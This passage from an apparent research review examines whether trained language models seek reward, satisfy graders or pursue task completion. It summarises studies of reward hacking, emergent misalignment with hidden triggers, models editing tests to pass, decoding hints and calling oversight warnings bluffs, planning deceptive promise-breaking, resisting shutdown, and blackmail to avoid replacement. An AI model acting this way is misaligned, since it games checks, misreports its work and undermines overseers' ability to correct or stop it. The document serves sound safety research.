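One way to try is inoculation prompting, in which developers rewrite the training instructions to permit, or even request, what the flawed grader rewards. In the example with ten tests, developers might add to the prompt that the program should pass every test even if one is wrong. An instruction-follower then passes all ten and no longer scores worse than a reward-seeker. For this reason, Redwood Research expects the technique to help desired motives compete with reward-seeking. After training, the developers remove the permission and hope that the unwanted behaviour stops.

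In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples without a grader. They rewrote answers to mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, learned both habits and used them when answering unrelated questions. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though often still in capitals. In another experiment, half the examples were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, about 60 percent of the model's answers were in Spanish and 40 percent in French. When the instruction accompanied only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

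The instruction probably works by making the Spanish less surprising. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The training penalty $-\ln p$ falls from 6.9 to 0.1, so training does little to change the weights in a way that produces Spanish everywhere. The capital letters are still surprising, so the model learns those. Consistent with this explanation, an instruction worked only if it described the behaviour. Tan and colleagues also taught a smaller model that an invented character speaks Spanish. Telling the model it was this character then worked as an inoculation too, although a similar attempt with capital letters was less successful.

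The same technique that affects habits of style, such as language and capitals, also affects something closer to a motive. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues produced this effect by training on insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and even unpopular tastes in the arts, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the general misbehaviour in all three cases.

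The models still wrote insecure code and expressed odd tastes without the instruction, so the prompt had largely preserved these narrow habits but changed what the models generalised from them. A model that writes insecure code with no explanation may come to act like a malicious assistant, whereas the added instruction already explains the malice.

Tan and colleagues report similar results from other researchers. They say that Wichers and colleagues (2025) used the technique to teach small open models new capabilities without making them less aligned, and that Azarbal and colleagues (2025) used a related method to make models exploit flawed rewards less in reinforcement learning.

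Anthropic's experiment is the closest to the dispute about language-model training because it used reinforcement learning on Anthropic's production tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially reduced the emergent misalignment that otherwise came from learning to hack. The developers removed the model's reasoning before grading, so the grader saw only the final answer. Permission in the prompt could thus change how the model generalised from hacking even though the hack still earned reward.

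MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary chat training as a remedy. Afterwards, one model behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned in some other contexts. A kludge of context-dependent motives would produce this pattern.

### What inoculation leaves behind

Dubiński and colleagues found that several remedies for emergent misalignment hide it without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20 percent were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a mix of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths harmless conversations. It gave misaligned answers to at most about 2 percent of ordinary questions, but to 31 percent when the prompt asked it to format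 its answer as Python code.

Inoculated models had similar hidden triggers. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 on many harmless examples and 90 personal questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a love of Wagner. All 90 answers used an unusual format. Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler in 31 percent of replies when a user asked for that format. For the inoculated copies, every training example included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Four of the ten copies never called themselves Hitler when the instruction was absent, and three did so in at most 1 percent of replies.

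When the instruction returned, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. Other instructions also brought the character back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The effect of a given instruction varied greatly between copies; for the request to be funny, it ranged from none to 90 percent. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the character completely, and only very similar wording revived it.

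The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the Hitler persona, which bears on the claim that models take their aims from the prompt. A model that followed the instruction would become less likely to play Hitler. These copies had instead learned to play him in contexts that resembled their training, even when instructed to do the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this interpretation. Prompts that revived a suppressed behaviour more strongly also produced internal activity closer to that of the original inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparisons of the text alone.

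Reinforcement learning may leave less misalignment behind, because the model learns from its own attempts instead of answers that someone else wrote. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, which it had produced under an inoculation prompt. When given the same prompt again, the model gave misaligned answers to about 12 percent of unrelated questions, compared with about 22 percent after training on another model's false answers. Prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning no longer had any effect. Training on the model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Including the model's reasoning in the training examples also reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

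These experiments don't fully support either side. Training on the same answers led to different general behaviour depending on the accompanying instructions, so what earned reward is not enough to predict a model's motives. This supports those who emphasise the prompt. But the prompts used in training also left dispositions in the weights, which later prompts could activate without containing any instruction to do so. A disposition that appears only near its trigger is too narrow to be a drive. It would have to appear in nearly every context, which might happen if the trigger were as common as an unfinished task or the prospect of a grade.

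## Evidence that models learn to satisfy the grader

A model that follows instructions and one that tries to satisfy the grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards following the instructions. To tell them apart, researchers can read what a model writes while it reasons, or set up cases in which the grader and the instructions conflict. Three linked studies took these approaches with checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The checkpoints come from a period of reinforcement learning that aimed only to make the model more capable, before any safety training, so they show the effects of this kind of training on its own. Because they all come from a single training run, the studies do not amount to three independent confirmations.

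### Thinking about how the task will be graded

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (OpenAI, March 2026), describes how the model's reasoning changed during this stretch. In tabletop games, players metagame when they choose a move using knowledge from outside the game. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario described in its task. In one example, the prompt told the model not to use code. In its private reasoning, the model considered running some anyway, then decided against it, giving as its reason that someone might inspect the record.

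Models like o3 write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can flag passages of this kind. The share of flagged attempts rose during training on both alignment tests and OpenAI's internal tests of hard engineering. The narrower habit of remarking that the situation looks like an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the engineering tests. The model had not trained on alignment tasks, so this habit must have come from training on other tasks.

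Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether longer reasoning explained the increase. In one alignment test, where the model records readings above a permitted limit and is pressured to falsify the log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives had a clearer effect. In another test, the model is told that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold will block its release. In an altered version, scoring below the threshold blocks release. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to answer badly on purpose.

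Over the same period, the model did not get significantly better at telling test records from real ones when asked. Training therefore seems to have changed how readily the model reasons about evaluation more than how well it can recognize a test. Critics of the original argument would expect this, since reasoning about the grader can help on nearly every task.

However, a model can think about its grader without trying to satisfy it. In another test, the model answers a survey in private and then has to give a safety board a copy. Over training, the model reasoned more and more about what would earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the beginning. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments throughout this period, and the late checkpoint showed no sign of the malicious character that emergent misalignment produces.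 The clearest change in behaviour was that the model searched its surroundings more often for a program that might be grading it.

Critics of the published transcripts doubt that metagaming is defined clearly enough to be counted. Players of a tabletop game know from the rules what belongs to the game, but a prompt comes with no such rules. Two people may send the same request for a program, one wanting the model to ignore the grading entirely and the other expecting it to consider how the program will be tested, as a conscientious worker would. To tell which person it is dealing with, the model has to think about who wrote the prompt and why, which already counts as metagaming.

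In one disputed transcript, the late checkpoint had to say whether a question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", which it could not answer without considering where the question came from. Schoen and Nitishinskaya offer this transcript as an example of reasoning that is hard to interpret, and they say that metagaming is not harmful in itself. This objection makes the percentages poor measures of anything undesirable. It weakens the evidence from the trend less, because the early and late checkpoints faced the same tests. But a model that had simply become more thoughtful about what people want from it might produce a similar trend.

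Safety training reduced metagaming in two tests and increased it in a third. In the log-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent of attempts at the late checkpoint to 2.7 percent in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In the test where a high score blocks release, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Even the large fall in metagaming is ambiguous, because the model may have stopped writing such thoughts down while continuing to act on them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also mention, though they did not study it in depth, that further capability training after safety training increased reasoning about reward.

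Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. They could count only what the models wrote down, but rates this low are still evidence against a habit of reasoning about graders in every situation.

### A number and a hint

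The evidence is less ambiguous when the user's request directly conflicts with what the grader rewards. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a puzzle in which the prompt asks for an even number, but the attached data includes a hint that an odd one will be rewarded. This reverses the roles in the odd-number example from Højmark and colleagues. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. The wording of the instruction had a large effect on the rates, but the late checkpoint's rate remained the highest.

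The model responded to what the reward field's label meant, rather than using the hint just because it was conspicuous in the prompt. The researchers tested this by renaming the field. When they gave it a name for something undesirable, such as "cost" or "loss", the model did not follow the hint. When they called it "score" or "grade", the model followed the hint increasingly as training went on. They also wrote the hint in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language that consists of a few punctuation marks. By the end of training, the model would decode the hint in its reasoning and then use it.

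Next, the researchers tried to rule out honest confusion. They added a statement that using the hint would be misaligned, then increasingly emphatic instructions not to use it. The late checkpoint still used it some of the time. Warnings did not stop it either. One version of the prompt included a warning that a certain percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The stated percentage had some effect, but the model sometimes used the hint even when a check was almost certain. Another version included a warning that a human would read the reasoning behind any response that violated the instructions. The late checkpoint sometimes reasoned its way to the conclusion that this was a bluff, on the grounds that the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

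The warnings are a weaker test than the prohibition. Neither warning mentioned a loss of reward, so a policy that only maximized its score had little reason to respond to them. The prohibition was unambiguous, so the late checkpoint's occasional disobedience is hard to reconcile with pure instruction-following, though its sensitivity to wording suggests that instructions still influenced it.

Participants in the discussion attached to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagree about why the released o3 has lower rates. One doubts that OpenAI trained o3 on puzzles like this one, and so suspects that safety training mostly reduced the behaviour for the right reasons. A defender of the study replies that o3 still hacks rewards in real use, and that when it declines to follow the hint, it often reasons at length that it is probably in an alignment test. If that thought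 causes the good behaviour, safety training has taught the model which answer the graders of such tests prefer. Altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes would settle the point, but nobody in the discussion had yet done this.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A hint about the grader in the prompt may let the model recognise that it is being tested, so Højmark and colleagues put the information into the model's weights instead. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, begins with a description of an imaginary world in which a false claim is true, for example, that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python). Another language model expands the description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals. The researchers then train the model to predict these documents,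 as in pretraining. Afterwards the model can recall the claim and may act on it without any mention of it in the prompt. The documents describe only the grader's preferences and never show an AI system complying, because the model might then imitate what it had read.

Teaching a model one claim at a time did not show which authority it was trying to please. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European Union law required list comprehensions. The model started writing them, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply with the law. Its behaviour changed by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents named. Similarly, a helpful model taught that graders reward list comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and so look like a grader-satisfier.

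Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each copy of a model two opposed claims. One copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions and that users prefer explicit loops, which build the list one item at a time. A second copy learns the reverse. Let $p_1$ be the share of the first copy's programs that contain list comprehensions, and $p_2$ the same share for the second copy, which believes that the rival authority, here users, likes them. The measure of reward-seeking is the log-odds gap between the two copies:

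$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions in 90 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent. The gap is then $2.2-(-0.85)$, or about 3. A model that follows the rival authority has a negative gap. A model with its own preference for list comprehensions uses them equally often in both cases, so its gap is zero.

The logarithm makes changes comparable when a feature is very rare or very common. Rises from 50 to 58 percent and from 2 to 10 percent are both 8 points, but the second multiplies the odds by more than five. The log-odds increase by 0.3 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Højmark and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, which keeps the measure finite when a feature never appears.

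They used three minor coding choices: list comprehensions or loops, double or single quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The authorities were the grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and, as a control, invented EU regulations. Each side of a conflict got 4,600 documents and nearly the same amount of text, so that repetition would not favor either claim.

### A check on models with planted loyalties

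Højmark and colleagues first tested whether the method could identify a loyalty by applying it to models whose loyalties they had planted. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, tasks in which satisfying the user, the grader and the leadership required incompatible actions, and told it which one to serve. They kept the attempts in which it followed this instruction and had it rewrite its reasoning so that the loyalty appeared to be its own. For each authority, they then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model to imitate the attempts that served it.

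On short Python exercises, the method identified all three loyalties. For example, the copy loyal to the grader used list comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader liked them and users did not than in the reverse case. On three further coding tests, the method also correctly identified the copies loyal to the grader and the leadership, but the copy meant to be loyal to users appeared to favour the grader slightly over users on all three.

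Højmark and colleagues blame this result more on the user's copy than on the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, so loyalty to users had to overcome that tendency. Loyalty to users was also the weakest of the three loyalties. When asked directly whom it served, the user's copy named users on 82 percent of questions, while the grader's copy named the grader on 99 percent. The user's copy still favored users more than the original model did on all four tests.

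This explanation is plausible, but a positive gap still does not prove that the grader is a model's strongest loyalty, since the method gave the wrong answer in a case where the researchers knew the right one. The method did detect the direction of change, so comparisons between versions of the same model, with the same documents, are more trustworthy than any single gap. The planted loyalties may also be shallow, because the copies acquired them by imitating a fairly small number of examples. A loyalty that grows during long reinforcement learning might respond differently.

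### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment compares four checkpoints from the o3 run. For each checkpoint, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies to cover every pair of authorities, every feature and both directions, and tested them on 14 coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the rival was the user, the leadership or EU law. The estimated probability of an increase rounds to 1.000 in all three cases. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anything they read about authorities.

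The increase was clear on the short Python exercises and on a task that involves a promise. The probability of an increase was only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the rival, on a set of programming exercises that the model solves over several steps with tools. The grader's advantage over the user probably shrank on a task that combines coding with a moral dilemma. The weak evidence on the multi-step exercises matters because they resemble everyday programming more than the short ones do. Højmark and colleagues do not know the reason for it. These tasks may prompt less reward-seeking, or the model may be less likely to recall the documents while working on them.

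Recall may confound the whole experiment, because later checkpoints mentioned the implanted claims more often while they worked. Among the attempts with the longest reasoning on ten of the tasks, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1 to 11 percent. The researchers repeated the analysis using only attempts in which the model recalled a preference correctly and got none wrong. The grader's advantage still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But this filter removed nearly all of the early checkpoint's attempts on those ten tasks, leaving little data for comparison. More frequent recall may also be part of what the experiment is meant to measure. On the four tasks where the researchers sorted the mentions by authority, the checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences and almost never anyone else's.

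Most users don't care about quotation marks, so Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on honesty. In the promise task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a program, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can keep the promise and report that it could not do the job, or break the promise and finish. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the job finished no matter what. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke the promise, and the log-odds gaps calculated from those shares.

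| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87 percent of the time even before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewards honesty cut promise-breaking to 9 percent. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because both discuss honesty and promises at length.

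The late checkpoint's two results also help to distinguish policies that score alike in training. A policy aimed only at finishing the job would have broken the promise in both cases. One aimed at serving the company's leadership would have broken it mainly when the leadership wanted the job finished, but the opposite happened. In this task at least, the grader's presumed preferences influenced the checkpoint's behavior more than finishing the job or serving the leadership did. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint reasons that an honest report would fail the unit tests. It plans to make the promise and then break it, and describes this plan as deception.

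A second task, in which the model can falsify reports to regulators, gave the same pattern. The difference between the two beliefs was small early in training and large late in training. However, both tasks resemble situations that the documents describe, so the model did not have to apply its new beliefs to anything very unfamiliar.

### After training on reward hacking

The o3 comparison does not show which part of the training increased reward-seeking. A more direct test used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests, gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues, who had no part in that training, applied their method to each cheating model and to its original version.

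On the short Python exercises, the grader's advantage over each of its three rivals was the difference in how often the model wrote list comprehensions. Training on reward hacking raised the average advantage from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

This result is hard to explain if such models learn only a bundle of habits. A model could learn to edit test files without any notion of a grader, but the documents never mentioned test files, and a fixed habit of editing them would not make a model switch to list comprehensions when it learns that a grader likes them. Training on one kind of cheating had apparently made the models more responsive to graders' wishes in general. Selection across varied tasks could also strengthen this kind of broad motive.

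The effect on Kimi K2.5 was much smaller, for at least two possible reasons. The documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company. Redwood Research also had the impression, independently of these measurements, that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. On the promise task, Kimi's gaps were smaller or negative. These estimates are very uncertain, partly because Kimi almost never used one of the two styles of error handling.

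These experiments measure how strongly a model responds to one authority compared with another. An influence the researchers did not include, such as the written rules that OpenAI trains its models to follow, might outweigh the grader. Most of the tasks were also short and simple, so the experiments provide little evidence about long projects.

### Newer models

Reports on newer models suggest that o3 is not the only model that is aware of graders. Højmark and colleagues summarise several system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), early training snapshots of the model speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adapted their answers to it. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training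 episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading.

The card for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) adds causal evidence. The model's internal activity distinguished environments that were easy to hack from those that were not, and did so more strongly as training went on. When researchers altered this activity to suppress the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had helped it score well. It might have helped legitimately, by letting the model anticipate what good code must handle. The experiment does not show whether the model would satisfy the grader when that conflicted with what a user wanted.

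Other reports describe behaviour that is harder to excuse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test suite. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Both models worked against the grading process, but neither case shows how the model would behave without one.

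Newer models are also harder to test. Højmark and colleagues tried a simpler version of their experiment, in which the prompt states what the grader and a rival authority prefer. Both the early and late o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the researchers did not see the increase from early to late that they had found with the document method. In several versions, the early checkpoint appeared to favour the grader more. The late checkpoint reasoned at greater length about what the test might be for and was worse at following instructions in general, so the researchers could not easily attribute its answers to any one motive.

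GPT-5.5, a later model that had been through safety training, favoured the grader by 19 points over one rival and by 40 over the other when the conflict appeared in the user's message. When the researchers added a one-line label at the top that hinted at a hidden purpose, the model went against the grader by 9 and 5 points. In one transcript, the model wrote that the stated preference might be a trap to see whether it would choose the grade over OpenAI. If it sided with OpenAI because of that suspicion, it may still have been trying to satisfy whoever was scoring the test.

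Teaching beliefs through documents avoids this problem only while models accept the beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had other models scan about 80,000 attempts for signs of doubt, and found one in which the model wondered whether the implanted information was a red herring. The scan could detect only doubts that a model wrote down. They are unsure whether the method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide the preferences the experiment is meant to reveal.

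## Evidence that models learn to finish the task

A model that aims to finish its tasks is hard to distinguish from one that aims to satisfy the grader or obey the user, because graders usually reward finished work and users normally want their tasks done. Finishing counts as a separate aim only if the model keeps pursuing it when the instruction no longer supports it, for example because the task proves impossible, someone tells the model to stop, or a new goal replaces the old one.

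Even a model that persists in such cases may have an aim that ends with the task. An agent that refuses to abandon a half-written program might have no interest in programming the next day. A drive would have to carry over from one task to the next, but most experiments test persistence only within a single task.

### Tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built coding tasks that an honest agent cannot pass. They took problems from two existing benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, if the specification implies that a function returns 4 for the input 2, the altered test in the "one-off" version requires 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires 5, so the function would have to return both 4 and 5. The prompt told agents not to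 modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one, so any pass counts as cheating.

On a set of 349 realistic software repairs, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On 103 self-contained programming problems, it passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that gave a special answer whenever it detected a test.

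A task-finisher and a grader-satisfier would both cheat here, the first because passing the tests completes the repair even if it ignores the specification, and the second because the tests are the grader. Distinguishing them requires a task whose completion the grader does not reward. In a promise-breaking experiment of this kind by Højmark and colleagues, the grader's presumed preferences influenced a late o3 checkpoint more than finishing the task did.

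The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often agents cheated on the conflicting version of the self-contained problems. The loosest prompt asked agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, so an agent that cheated was obeying half of a contradictory request. Removing the demand to pass the tests made little difference, and GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85 percent of the problems with either prompt. The strictest prompt, which told agents to stop and explain, cut the rate to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3. On the software repairs, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

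In these runs, an agent whose solution failed got feedback and had to keep going. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting repairs fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An agent determined to complete the repair would not have used an exit that left it undone, so much of the OpenAI models' cheating seems to come from having no acceptable way to stop. This result doesn't rule out a model that tries to satisfy its grader, because such a model would also flag the task if it expected honest reports to score well.

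Repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting repairs only slightly, from 33 to 38 percent. Models cheated more on tasks that had been easy in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest that in a difficult repair, even an agent looking for a shortcut needs more time to understand the software.

### How widely models differ

The eight models Zhong and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they cheated. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 each cheated on about half of the conflicting repairs. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, cheated so rarely that the researchers had only 13 examples to classify, even after pooling its runs from two kinds of agent software.

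GPT-4.1 seldom cheated, and the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, even though more capable models generally cheated more. Training on many tasks therefore does not inevitably make models finish by any means. Something besides the use of reinforcement learning must explain the differences, such as the quality of the graders, training against cheating, or the capability of the model, but the rates alone are not enough to identify which.

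They are also weaker evidence about aims than about behaviour, since a model with a low rate might still aim to finish the task but give more weight to the rules.

Models have also cheated outside software repair. Britain's AI Security Institute checked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, and defined cheating as leaving the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five frontier models cheated, though no prompt asked them to. The institute used another language model to read the records, and treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed cases. When asked afterwards, the models called their shortcuts wrong less than half the time. Some may have misread the rules. If so, those cases would be mistakes about the task and weaker evidence of an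 aim that overrides it.

### When someone calls a halt

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some models kept working after a warning that they were about to be shut down. The models were solving a series of mathematics problems when they were told that asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses the group's fuller study of thirteen models. Three of them (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

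Palisade then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Shutdown avoidance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the prompt made clear that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. The user had asked for finished problems without making clear whether a shutdown took precedence. The team built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition. It counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the next problem, so a run failed if the model took any other action first, even if it then complied.

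| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. These rates are not directly comparable with Palisade's, because Palisade counted only models that succeeded in avoiding shutdown. The DeepMind team also tested Palisade's clarified wording and found it less effective than the team's own wording.

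Gemini's written reasoning gives some support to the idea that it is a task-finisher. When it did not comply, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. But it also often took the warning for part of the puzzle. It wondered about this in 33 percent of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, and in 89 percent of the smaller number of non-compliant runs with an instruction to allow shutdown.

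The two groups disagree less than their reports suggest. A member of the Palisade team later wrote that both sides attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete the task, and that neither attributes it to a general wish to survive. They differ more over how much can be concluded from the results with clarified instructions. A sceptic can point out that an explicit instruction removes only the behaviour it names, and that no user can list every unwanted way of finishing a job. The reply is that an aim is much easier to control if a sentence in the prompt can override it.

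A model that takes a new aim from each prompt could work out every time that a shutdown would prevent it from succeeding. It would then resist shutdown in task after task without any lasting aim, like the optimiser with a swappable goal. Critics of the ambiguity explanation consider this nearly as dangerous as a fixed drive. Defenders of that explanation answer that a prompt that supplies an aim can also limit it, and that the clarified instructions worked this way.

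The condition with a shutdown after the task is the best evidence here about whether models have an aim that carries over from one task to the next. A model with a general aim of finishing tasks would have a reason to stay running, since it could complete no more tasks once it was off. All three models complied with the shutdown every time, but the test was mild because the prompt gave them no further work.

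Thorstad gives other reasons not to infer too much from Palisade's results. The results come from a single task in which resistance did no serious harm, and most of the thirteen models provide little evidence of widespread resistance. He also finds the original behaviour unsurprising, since the models had been told to finish the task and had no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt them. This is a fair point about how dangerous the behaviour is, but we would expect a model that has learned to finish tasks to persist through an interruption.

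An aim of finishing the current task cannot explain all resistance to shutdown or replacement. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails about a supervisor who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In a related Anthropic experiment, the prompt gave the models no explicit goal and the planned replacement had the same goals as they did, yet most of them still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

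### Competing goals over a long task

Pressuring a model toward a different goal tests persistence more gradually than shutting it down does. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, set the agent's goal as either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Each stock served one goal at the expense of the other. The agent then received emails and news articles containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to adopt it.

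The researchers compared each run with a run free of pressure. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the budget that went into the right stocks without pressure, and $\phi_e$ the share under pressure, then the drift in the agent's purchases is

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e)$$

An agent that invests 80 percent of its budget correctly without pressure and 60 percent under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only goal reduced drift significantly in every model. A goal stated just once, in plain words, had a fairly weak effect on the models' behavior.

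In another test, Arike and colleagues prompted an agent to pursue profit first, as a temporary means, and then return to cutting emissions. They were looking for early signs of intrinsification, in which a system comes to treat a means as a permanent end. This is close to the question of whether finishing a task can become an aim in itself. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its instructions almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens. In 240 runs, it never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, and its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit.

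An agent that keeps buying profitable stocks may be repeating its earlier actions rather than showing an attachment to profit. To test this, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier messages and actions with meaningless strings. Drift after the switch increased with the number of strings, and the models that had drifted most before tended to drift most here too. The strings contained no profit-seeking for the agent to become attached to, so pattern copying is a better explanation. Drift was much lower when the researchers instead used one long message that repeated a single token, so length alone was not responsible. They call the evidence for copying only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

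In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models. All except GPT-4o mini hardly drifted from the profit goal over 30 rounds. But many did drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the stated goal. So copying may still matter, even in models that resist argument well. In a second setting, where agents set the order of a queue of emergency patients, most models recovered from the inherited drift.

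The same researchers also had each model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then edited the original system prompt to ask for lower emissions. They didn't announce the change, and ran 10 more rounds. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, as a model attached to its first task would. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason before acting. This suggests that the standard version overlooked the edit or copied its earlier moves, although Menon and colleagues don't rule out that it deliberately ignored the new goal.

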